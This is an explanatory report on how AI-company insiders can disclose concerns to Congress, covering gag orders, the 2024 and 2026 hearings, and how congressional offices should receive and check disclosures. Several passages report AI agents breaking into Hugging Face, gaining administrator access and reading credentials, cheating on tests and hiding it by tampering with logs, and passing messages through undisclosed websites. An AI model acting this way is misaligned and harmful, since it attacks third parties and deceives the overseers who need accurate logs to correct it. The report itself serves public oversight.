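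Sarah Wynn-Williams's case suggests that an insider can testify to Congress and still be barred from discussing the same facts elsewhere. That could matter a great deal to an AI researcher, who may need to explain a technical warning to journalists, other researchers and future employers. Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), a statement from her law firm, says Meta also asked the arbitrator to make her disclose future public appearances. By June 2026 a second arbitrator had declined to lift the order or dismiss the request for penalties.

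That month Wynn-Williams sued in federal court in California. One of her arguments would help AI insiders if it succeeded. She says the arbitration rules allow only relief that a court could grant, and that the First Amendment bars a court from silencing someone before deciding whether the speech is protected. Meta's best answer is that she agreed to both the restriction and arbitration, and took money in return.

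Another of Wynn-Williams's arguments would rarely help AI company insiders. The law Spottiswoode testified for lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration agreements made before the dispute arose. Wynn-Williams says it covers her case because the fight over her disclosures began years after she signed. Meta could reply that the harassment came before the agreement. Either way, an engineer who warns only about explosives could not use that law. California's Silenced No More Act, which covers separation agreements, may not help either, because it protects disclosures about unlawful acts in the workplace.

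The court heard arguments on 20 August 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Even if Wynn-Williams wins, the order will have restricted her for well over a year. Arbitration also creates a risk that Spottiswoode did not face in court. If an arbitrator misapplies the witness privilege, the Federal Arbitration Act gives courts only narrow grounds to overturn the award, which generally do not include ordinary legal error.

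### Agreements that make an exception for Congress

A company that controls an insider's equity can punish a disclosure without suing, by cancelling the equity, as OpenAI threatened to do in its 2024 exit terms. The witness privilege then helps less, because it is a defense to a lawsuit, and here the insider is the one who has to sue. The insider would argue that the contract does not permit the cancellation, or that a penalty for informing Congress is void. That argument is strongest after a subpoena, but the insider must still pay for the case and wait for the result.

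Grassley's letter of 1 August 2024 to Sam Altman about OpenAI's agreements followed a complaint to the SEC by OpenAI whistleblowers. Grassley's staff had already requested records from the company twice in July. He asked three questions, with a deadline of 15 August:

- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, with copies of any new agreements;
- how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed it;
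- how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how they had ended.

The second question was the most revealing, because employees who need permission to approach the government must first identify themselves to the company. But Grassley was then the Budget Committee's ranking minority member and could not compel an answer. The following year he said that such agreements keep people from coming to Congress. He added that his AI whistleblower bill would not end companies' rights to confidentiality, according to his office.

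Twitter's settlement with Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, shows that a company can restrict what a former employee says publicly and still let him testify to Congress. In September 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter had agreed in June to pay him about $7 million. He reportedly promised not to speak publicly about his time there or disparage the company, except in congressional hearings and whistleblower complaints to the government. He testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that September.

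Such an exception might not protect a phone call to an aide if it covers only hearings, and if it covers only testimony "required by law", the insider would still need a subpoena from the committee chair. A clause that permits any communication with members of Congress, committees and their staff would protect the insider starting with the first call.

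## The September 2024 Senate hearing and later testimony by AI insiders

On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked at or helped govern large AI companies testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. None of them is known to have been subpoenaed. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the ranking member.

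This was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing in that Congress, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). Sam Altman had testified at an earlier one, in May 2023. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the 2023–2024 series overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. At the September 2024 hearing, Hawley told the four witnesses that the executives who had testified previously always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

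| Witness | Role inside a company | How the role ended | Work in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Member of OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 | Left in November 2023, when Altman returned as chief executive days after the board dismissed him | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| William Saunders | OpenAI researcher for three years, working on how to control advanced AI | Resigned in February 2024 | Not stated |
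| Margaret Mitchell | Google researcher from 2016, who started its Ethical AI team | Google fired her in 2021 and accused her of taking confidential files | Chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face |
| David Evan Harris | Worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 | Left in 2023 | Teacher at the University of California, Berkeley, and adviser on technology law |

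### What the witnesses told the senators

The most important non-public information came from Saunders, who said that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gives no dates or technical details, and its only attachment is the "Right to Warn" letter. The claim was still specific enough for the subcommittee to check by asking OpenAI for security audits and access logs, but the subcommittee is not publicly known to have done so.

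He also said that OpenAI would promise customers a release date before deciding how much safety testing to do.

Saunders warned the senators that OpenAI's newest model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, a finding OpenAI had published five days earlier. He added that, in his judgment, the company had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigor and so might miss a more dangerous ability in a later model.

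He thought a company could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He saw at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, though he expected it would probably take longer. Besides making this forecast, he reported that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

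Toner's testimony focused mainly on the difference between how people inside and outside AI companies talk about AGI. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that policymakers often treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, while scientists and engineers at the leading companies treat it as an entirely serious goal. Many of these scientists and engineers thought they could reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought they could in one to three. Many also believed it could be extremely dangerous.

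Toner also wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that the press had already reported. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had later launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and employees worried that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments.

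Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 testimony that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and built in safety "at all levels", and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said it could be. She said the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and whether the safety team joined at the start or a couple of weeks before launch. Her answer provided no evidence that Altman had misled the senators, but it gave them better questions to ask him.

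Mitchell and Harris explained why companies neglect safety even when they employ people to work on it. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony* that Google rewarded staff with promotions and raises for launching products. An employee who prevents a scandal cannot prove that it would have happened. Mitchell told the senators that people who work on safety therefore get fewer promotions and seldom become leaders who could change the company. Her solution at Google was to create "model cards", which staff could launch. These documents describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

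Harris had heard the same complaint at Facebook, where an acquaintance said he never joined teams like Harris's because they could not show results. Both teams Harris had worked on had since disappeared. He said that people at two or more of the largest technology companies compared regulators to a bear chasing a group of runners, where a company only had to avoid being the slowest. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, also warned that industry lobbyists persuade legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which makes a rule voluntary. He and Mitchell spoke from experience, but mostly about habits across the industry, which a committee would find harder to investigate than a specific lapse.

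### What they asked for on whistleblowing

Of the seven senators, only Blumenthal asked about whistleblower protection. The others asked about subjects such as deepfakes, privacy and journalism.

Saunders wanted AI employees to have a point of contact in government, staffed by people who understand the technology and can act on what they hear. He also wanted legal protection for reports of harm or risk to society, even when no one suspects a violation of law.

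Mitchell said employees do not know when they may speak or whether doing so would break a nondisclosure agreement. She had tried to work out the rules for herself. She wanted an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff at orientation. Toner connected the problem to the lack of AI regulation. She said an employee worried about a lawful but dangerous practice has to guess whether it is enough of a financial issue for the SEC. Harris did not answer this question.

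Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended, similarly concludes that many important problems will have to wait if the law protects only reports of illegal conduct. S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would largely meet Saunders's second request. It would also cover a current or former employee who reported the security weaknesses he described, because those weaknesses could have let someone steal a leading model. But the bill does not create the expert point of contact he asked for, so an employee would still have to choose among regulators, law enforcement and 535 members of Congress.

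### The witnesses' legal exposure

Mitchell wrote that the subcommittee had invited her, and none of the four mentioned a subpoena. If they testified by choice, the privilege for legislative witnesses still protected them against defamation suits, but they had a weaker defense against breach-of-contract claims. The appeals court had not yet decided *Chishti*, which extended the privilege to one such claim.

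Saunders had the most to lose. He told the senators about OpenAI's exit agreement but did not say whether he had signed it. He told TIME that he might lose millions. OpenAI had reduced that risk four months before the hearing by dropping its threat to cancel vested equity. Saunders still depended somewhat on the company, because shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation.

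OpenAI could also have argued that the security weaknesses were confidential. Saunders described them in general terms and in the past tense, so the company would have had trouble proving that his testimony caused it any loss. OpenAI is not known to have sued him. A current employee who gave the same testimony would have been at greater risk, because OpenAI could have fired them and they would probably have had no federal claim.

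Toner's position differed because she had been a director. Directors generally owe their company a duty of confidentiality, and most whistleblower laws protect only workers. She told Hawley that she would answer as far as she could without breaching her confidentiality obligations, and her examples all came from published reports. As a result, she revealed less about OpenAI than a former researcher did, even though she had overseen the company. A subpoena might have let her say more.

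Mitchell had left Google more than three years earlier and revealed little confidential information about it. Her relationship with her current employer, Hugging Face, was more delicate, and she testified in a personal capacity. Harris said that Hugging Face was still hosting versions of an image generator whose training data included child sexual abuse images, but that he did not expect her to respond on the company's behalf. She said she had not known about this and offered to follow up with him.

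Harris did not say whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Meta. If he had, he might have risked arbitration like the case Meta began against Sarah Wynn-Williams six months after the hearing.

Little is known about how the four witnesses prepared. The law professor Lawrence Lessig had represented the "Right to Warn" signatories without charge that June, but no public account says that he or any other lawyer advised Saunders on his testimony. Mitchell said she had met congressional staff. Blumenthal told Toner he knew there were limits on what she could discuss, which suggests that they or their staff had discussed them beforehand. It is not publicly known whether anyone checked Saunders's security claim before he made it or gave OpenAI a chance to respond.

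### What followed the hearing

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers since the hearing. Six senators introduced such a bill, S. 1792, eight months later. Three of them, Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, had questioned the witnesses. The hearing may have helped persuade them, but Chuck Grassley, who led the bill, had begun asking OpenAI about its employment agreements before the hearing.

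Hawley and Blumenthal published their plan for licensing and overseeing AI companies a year before the hearing. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of the most advanced models. By then Republicans controlled the Senate and Blumenthal no longer chaired the subcommittee.

On the day of the hearing, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes that Harris had helped write, too soon for the hearing to have influenced him. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that would have protected whistleblowers. California enacted narrower whistleblower protections a year later in SB 53.

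The hearing also did not produce OpenAI's main concessions, which came before it. The company changed its exit agreements in May, after press reports, and announced a more independent safety committee the day before the witnesses testified. That summer's congressional inquiries preceded the hearing as well. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan based their August letter to Altman partly on a newspaper report of the insiders' warnings in June.

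In September 2026, senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Blumenthal was among the senators who wrote to the company that month.

### The 2024 forecasts two years later

Saunders warned the senators that advanced AI might conduct cyberattacks autonomously, and this happened less than two years later. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, where Mitchell had been working when she testified. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, gave those figures in testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

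Saunders had also warned that future systems might hide misbehavior from the people supervising them. Painter testified that the agents cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted that OpenAI had described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable".

Later events partly supported his security warning. The agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). That confirms that the company's internal defenses were weak in 2026, but it doesn't confirm that employees could have stolen GPT-4 years earlier.

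The evidence on biological weapons is more limited. In July 2025 OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it reserves for models that might help novices cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices such help.

The three-year period in Saunders's AGI forecast ends in September 2027. Toner gave no date, but she told Blackburn that all the top companies were developing agents that could act on their own. She said the agents of 2024 were still "pretty basic". By 2026 such agents were the main subject of a Senate hearing.

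### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

Insiders who testified to Congress in 2025, such as Wynn-Williams, spoke mainly about Meta's conduct as a social media company. Interest in AI insiders grew again in September 2026, when senators called for AI rules after safety warnings from researchers at Anthropic (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). On 16 September, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for both parties. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Speakers at a private briefing do not normally testify under oath, and the public gets no transcript.

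Two weeks later, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, testified before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chaired. Altman declined an invitation to appear.

Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He argued that humans would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, dependent on AI-written explanations of what was happening. He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had earlier achieved reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they followed human intentions. He asked for much more transparency from AI companies and for limits on the share of their computing power they use for AI research. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, estimated that the current share was about half at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested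 10% as an example of a limit.

He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he could not describe the incident firsthand. To show how its researchers now worked, he quoted a current employee, Dan Selsam, who had written publicly that he barely looked at raw code anymore. The newest facts came from Painter, whose organization, METR, had examined the incident with OpenAI's permission. But Kokotajlo said that METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had only six days on the premises.

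Toner had argued in 2024 that companies used competition with China as an excuse to avoid regulation. Senators still disagreed about this in 2026, and not along party lines. Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate freely.

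### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October 2026

Five days later Kokotajlo testified again, this time to the New York City Council. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022, to consider ten AI bills. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, appeared remotely under subpoena. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic the month before, came in person without a subpoena (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

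Coxon had the most recent inside knowledge. He said AI wrote most of the code at these companies and people no longer checked it very carefully. According to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), he described his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself. He also thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, a much more pessimistic forecast than Saunders had given the Senate.

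Turner gave the most specific account of a company's decisions. He had opposed a Google contract with the Pentagon because, he said, it had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed the contract before the executives had finished reviewing the proposals. Turner had already published this account in July, and the hearing put it on an official record.

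Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified, and none could quantify the worst-case risk. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said she planned to go to court.

It is not publicly known whether Kokotajlo and Turner asked for their subpoenas. A subpoena from a city council may protect a witness less than one from Congress. New York authorities generally cannot enforce a subpoena against a person in another state, so if either man testified from outside New York, his former employer could argue that he testified voluntarily.

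The federal laws that protect reports to members of Congress do not mention city councils. If Turner had still worked at Google, the defense contractor law would not have covered his testimony to the council, but it might have covered a report to a senator that the contract posed a substantial and specific danger. New York's whistleblower law also covers reports to elected local bodies, but it might not help someone who had worked only in California.

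None of the witnesses at these hearings still worked for the company they criticized. Current employees take a greater risk even when they speak less publicly. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it fired them for violating its policy on sensitive information and denied punishing them for safety warnings. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Even S. 1792 would not have protected a warning given only to Greenblatt, because its protected recipients do not include private research groups.

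## How congressional offices receive and check a disclosure

An insider who contacts Congress privately depends on the staff who take the first call, and they are not required to follow a common procedure. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, warns that training and experience vary between members' offices. Even staff who are trying to help may accidentally reveal what an insider told them in confidence.

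### Where offices and insiders can turn

The House set up the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds to make this handling more consistent. The office gives House aides confidential advice on specific cases. It cannot take disclosures, so it offers an engineer who calls only general guidance and a list of places to go.

A House committee caps the staff of the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds at four. In 2025 the office gave 258 consultations on individual cases to 136 congressional offices, according to Devine, Jones and colleagues' *2025 Annual Report*. It answered 60 such inquiries in 2020. These figures cover all whistleblowers, not just those from technology companies.

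The advice reaches offices unevenly. In 2025, 57% of House offices had someone take the Ombuds' training, and only 44% had a designated contact for whistleblower matters. In the Ombuds' year-end survey, 84% of respondents said they had become more confident about working with whistleblowers, but only 8% said their office had strengthened its intake process. Just 15% of the staff surveyed replied, so these results may overstate the improvement. The Ombuds also closed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when its funding lapsed. During that time, House aides could still use some recorded training but could not get advice on a live case.

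The Senate has no equivalent office, although senators have led much of the questioning of AI companies. The Senate's lawyers told GAO in 2019 that they sometimes gave staff verbal advice when asked.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, lead the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus, a bipartisan group that promotes whistleblower laws. The caucus dates from 2015 and its House counterpart from 2016, according to POGO's *Working with Whistleblowers on Oversight and Investigations*. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so an insider who approaches one is in practice approaching a member's office. Grassley can offer more for now because he also chairs the Judiciary Committee, which has its own investigators. Republicans will lose the Senate's committee chairs in January 2027, when Democrats take control.

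GAO found that oversight committees, some authorizing committees and some individual members also invited tips directly through published email addresses, hotlines or web forms. Most of the forms ask which federal agency is involved, so an AI engineer would have to name the company instead. Some accept anonymous reports, which protect the engineer, but staff can't ask questions unless the engineer gives them a safe way to get in touch. Nobody counts the total number of disclosures Congress receives.

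Investigative subcommittees are better equipped to pursue a tip. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can examine private companies, and its chair can issue subpoenas without a vote. Richard Blumenthal, its ranking member in 2026, could become its chair under the new majority. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee has an oversight and investigations subcommittee.

Offices can also attract disclosures by showing interest. Oversight staff told GAO that they hear from more whistleblowers when a subject is in the news, and that a letter to an agency can encourage its employees to come forward. Letters to AI companies may work the same way. After the attack on Hugging Face, Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" in a letter that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted. OpenAI employees who read about the letter knew that at least one senator wanted details.

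### From first contact to follow-up

GAO's 2019 study advises congressional offices on handling a disclosure, from intake and prioritization to referral and follow-up. GAO based the advice on research, the procedures of federal watchdogs, and interviews with congressional staff and advocacy groups. It did not examine how far offices already followed the advice. GAO wrote for offices dealing with federal employees, contractors and grantees, so some of the advice applies to AI companies only by analogy.

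#### A secure first contact

House staff have been able to use Signal, an encrypted messaging app, on their official devices since early 2025. The Ombuds helped introduce encrypted web forms for members and committees. Encryption protects a message on its way to Congress, but not from someone who can see the sender's screen, so an engineer who fills in a form on a company laptop may reveal the disclosure to the employer.

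The message can also be mishandled after it arrives. If it goes to an inbox shared by interns and caseworkers, a dozen people may read it. GAO recommends limiting access to those who need the information. Staff may also not recognize the message as a disclosure. One respondent told the Ombuds that intake staff struggle to tell which correspondence "qualifies as a potential whistleblower complaint". An engineer who writes only that AI worries them may get the standard reply to constituents. A safer first message says that the engineer works for an AI company and has non-public information, and leaves the details for a later conversation.

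#### An agreement on confidentiality

"Confidential" can mean that the office will keep the engineer's name from the public, the company, other congressional offices or most of its own staff. The engineer and the office should agree on which of these groups may learn the name before discussing details. GAO advises staff to ask whistleblowers how far they are willing to share their identity and information, and to be open about how much anonymity the office can guarantee.

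The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* makes the member, chair or ranking member responsible for key decisions about the information and assigns one staff member to oversee the policy. This arrangement can fail when that staff member leaves. For example, if the engineer agreed that the office could mention the explosives test but not its date, and only the departing staff member knew this, their replacement might put the date in a letter.

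GAO's remedy is a secure tracking system with a file for each case. The file preserves the agreement, but others can read it. House rules make committee records the property of the House and generally give every member access to them, while the papers of a member's personal office belong to the member. An engineer should therefore ask who will be able to see the file and what will happen to it if the aide or the member leaves. These questions are urgent for anyone working with Senate committee staff in late 2026, because many of those staff will change jobs when the majority changes.

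#### No promises beyond the office's power

GAO warns staff "not to overpromise". An office can promise to ask the engineer before sharing their name, but not that the company won't guess who spoke, that an agency will act, or that the engineer will keep their job. The most dangerous promise is a casual assurance that the law protects anyone who talks to Congress. Federal law probably doesn't protect an engineer who does so from a private AI company with no federal contract. GAO says staff should explain the available channels without giving legal advice, which is one reason the engineer needs their own lawyer.

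Offices also have to choose which cases to take. GAO suggests that they set priorities in advance, such as dangers to public health or safety, and tell whistleblowers which kinds of disclosure they will pursue. Failing to reply can do more harm than declining promptly, because the whistleblower may spend months waiting when another committee would have taken the case.

#### Corroboration that does not expose the source

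Staff need to confirm the engineer's account, but asking the company about it can reveal who the engineer is. If a senator asks the company about the explosives test by name, managers may check who opened the test report and who had recently raised concerns.

Staff can reduce the risk by looking first for evidence outside the company. This is sometimes possible, as the Hugging Face case shows. In September 2026, six research groups said that OpenAI's agents had used at least 10 other undisclosed websites to pass messages, as Stan reported. A committee could ask OpenAI about that finding without revealing whether an employee had also mentioned it. A test that a company ran on its own computers may leave no evidence outside the company. GAO also suggests asking a whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous whether colleagues would be comfortable speaking, although each colleague who learns of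 the disclosure could also reveal it.

#### Referral with consent, and follow-up

An office that cannot handle a disclosure may send it to a committee or an agency. GAO advises staff to ask the whistleblower's permission first and, where appropriate, to let them review what the office plans to send. The whistleblower can then remove identifying details, such as the name of a small team.

After the first referral, an insider has less control over who sees the information. An agency may contact the company, or a second congressional office may publish the information while the first is still checking it. Staff should therefore ask the insider which other offices have the disclosure and whether they may contact those offices. Referring a document to an agency can also make it subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which covers agencies but not Congress, so the agency might have to rely on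 an exemption to keep the referral secret.

The office's last step is to tell the engineer what it did with the disclosure, even if it did nothing, and to ask later about delayed retaliation. An early check is especially useful because some retaliation complaints are due within 30 or 90 days. An aide who calls after three weeks can still prompt the engineer to see a lawyer in time.

### Whether staff can judge technical claims

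A careful office may protect its source and still misunderstand the disclosure. A committee aide can usually follow an allegation that a manager deleted a file, but will find it much harder to assess an allegation that a company measured a model's abilities in a misleading way.

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted an unnamed ranking member who said "it would be a waste" for staff to spend time learning extensively about AI and preferred to leave the subject to a proposed AI select committee. The member also said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. One lawmaker's remarks cannot establish what Congress thinks, but they suggest that an insider should begin with a fact staff can check rather than a forecast of human extinction.

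Staff turnover makes it hard for congressional offices to keep expertise. Legislative aides often spend only a year or two in the same position, and many cover several subjects at once. An aide who has learned how AI companies test models may leave before the next disclosure arrives.

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board with equal numbers from each party. The office had about 140 permanent staff when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The new Republican majority was cutting Congress's own budget, and critics thought the office was slow and duplicated others' work. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third that year. A revived office could give committee staff someone to call who understood the technology and did not work for an AI company. It would not by itself solve an insider's problem,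 because the original office's major studies often took more than a year.

GAO now does some of this work. In 2019 it set up a team for science, technology assessment and analytics, which has studied generative AI and advises Congress on technical questions. But GAO puts requests from committee leaders ahead of those from individual members. It also generally cannot compel a company that receives no federal money to hand over records, so it could help a committee understand a test without being able to obtain the results.

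Fellowships bring in people with more direct experience. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science place technical experts in congressional offices, usually for about a year. Insiders have reason to ask who pays these fellows. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped fund a group of the association's AI fellows, and that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, was paying for others through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Funding does not prove bias, but a committee would be unwise to give a confidential disclosure about OpenAI to a fellow whose program OpenAI had helped fund.

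Outside evaluators know the most about testing models, but they often need the company's permission to see what the insider saw, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. A government tester might be better placed to get that access. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

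#### The private briefing of 16 September 2026

Senators can also learn directly from experts, as they did at the private briefing Bernie Sanders held in September 2026. It was scheduled to last an hour, with Geoffrey Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. According to Stan, nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

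Cotra was probably the most useful speaker for senators who wanted to learn to check a company's account, because she had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Tegmark said afterward that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), but as a speaker and campaigner he was not a neutral judge. An hour-long session could help senators see why a disclosure mattered, but not teach their staff to read test logs. Because the companies were absent, senators could hear criticism that executives might have tried to soften, but nobody from OpenAI could correct a factual mistake.

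Privacy also has drawbacks. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that Congress should do this work in public. It criticizes the Senate's nine closed "AI Insight Forums" of 2023 for giving technology executives extraordinary access while leaving no comprehensive public record. Participants had a better impression. Fortune (2023) reported that Mike Capps, the head of an AI company who spoke at one forum, was pleasantly surprised by the senators' diligence. Both views can be right, since a closed session may teach senators a great deal while preventing outsiders from correcting what they hear. Such a session is also a poor place to share an insider's secret, because every senator and aide in the room could repeat it.

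### Checking a claim that a company misreported a test

Suppose the AI company publishes a safety report stating that its new model gave dangerous answers to 12 of the 100 questions testers asked about building explosives. The engineer tells a Senate committee that the true number was 72.

Both figures could be accurate. If the model has a 12% chance of giving a dangerous answer each time, and testers ask each question ten times, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. This calculation assumes that every question is equally likely to draw a dangerous answer and that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true in real tests, but it shows why staff should not assume that the lower figure is a lie. It may be more useful to ask why the company published the result for one attempt when a terrorist could try ten times.

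The committee would need evidence on several points:

| Question | Evidence to request | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company release the same model it tested? | Version numbers and test dates | The engineer saw results for an earlier version |
| Did the testers leave the safeguards on? | The settings for each test | The higher figure came from a version that the company never planned to release |
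| What counted as a dangerous answer? | Scoring rules and the score for each question | The two figures measure different things |
| Did the report leave out any tests? | A list of all tests, including abandoned ones | A software fault spoiled the missing test |
| Who knew about the higher figure? | Drafts of the report and messages about them | The people who wrote the report never saw it |

The engineer can explain what these records are called, who keeps them and which ones they saw personally. Staff can compare the scores without the model's instructions for making explosives, and should not collect those instructions over ordinary channels. If an expert has to read the model's answers, the committee should arrange a secure setting first.

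The committee then must request the records without exposing the engineer. A request for "the test with ten attempts" would point to the few people who knew about it. Staff could instead request every dangerous-capability test for all the models the company released that year, or send the same request to several companies. A broad request takes longer to answer and gives the company more choice over what it sends. Staff can partly offset this by asking at the start for a complete list of tests and telling the company to preserve its records. Asking early would alert managers, but waiting might let the company delete old data under a routine policy.

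An outside evaluator could meanwhile repeat the test on the public version of the model, without learning that an insider had come forward. If the model gave dangerous answers at a similar rate, the committee would have strong evidence of the danger, but not evidence that the company had hidden it. A much lower rate would not show that the engineer was wrong, because the company might have changed the model or added safeguards since the original test.

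The evidence the committee needs depends on what it plans to do. The engineer's credible first-hand account may justify a letter asking how the company calculated its 12% figure. Before publicly accusing the company of deception, the committee should have the test records and evidence that those responsible for the report knew about the higher figure. Drafts in which managers replaced 72% with 12% would let the committee support the accusation with the company's own documents, without naming the engineer.

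## Handling classified, hazardous and trade-secret material

The report on the explosives test could contain several kinds of sensitive material. The model's answers might help a bomber, the test methods may be trade secrets, and the test log names the engineer's colleagues. If the company ran the test for an intelligence agency, parts of the report may also be classified, meaning the government restricts access to them to protect national security. Congress has detailed rules for classified information but few for the other kinds.

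| Material | Who in Congress may receive it | Safest channel | What the insider risks by using another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Members, and aides with the right clearance and a need to know; committees can restrict access further | An inspector general, then a secure room at an intelligence committee | Prosecution, loss of clearance and loss of whistleblower protection |
| Unclassified but dangerous detail, such as a laboratory method or a working cyberattack | Any member or aide | A committee that has agreed in writing who will read it and where | A leak that helps an attacker, and sometimes a breach of export controls |
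| Trade secrets, including model weights | Any member or aide | A confidential report through a lawyer, or a committee's own request to the company | A lawsuit, dismissal or, less often, prosecution |
| Personal data | Any member or aide | A copy without names or identifying details | Claims under privacy law, and harm to the people described |

### Classified information inside Congress

The government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A private company's test result is therefore normally unclassified, even if it is alarming. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about their design regardless of who produced it, so a model's accurate answer about warhead design could be restricted even if no official has ever seen it.

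Each chamber has a security office that processes staff clearances, sets rules for storing documents and helps arrange secure rooms. The Senate created its office in 1987 and the House in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Members do not need clearances, because holding elected office gives them access. Representatives must swear not to disclose classified information, but senators take no such oath.

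Few of the aides who answer an insider's call can hear classified details. A representative may have only two personal aides with clearances, and a senator may have only two, or three if the senator sits on certain committees. Even with a Top Secret clearance, House personal aides cannot receive sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence under extra restrictions. An engineer on a National Security Agency (NSA) project may therefore have nobody on their representative's personal staff who can lawfully listen. Committee staff can hold higher clearances, but the committee's chair must request them, even for the minority party's aides.

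Congressional rules restrict where and how classified information is handled, as well as who may receive it. Senate rules forbid staff to discuss classified information over open phone lines, or to discuss anything above the Secret level in a senator's personal office. The House keeps Top Secret documents in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built and certified to resist eavesdropping.

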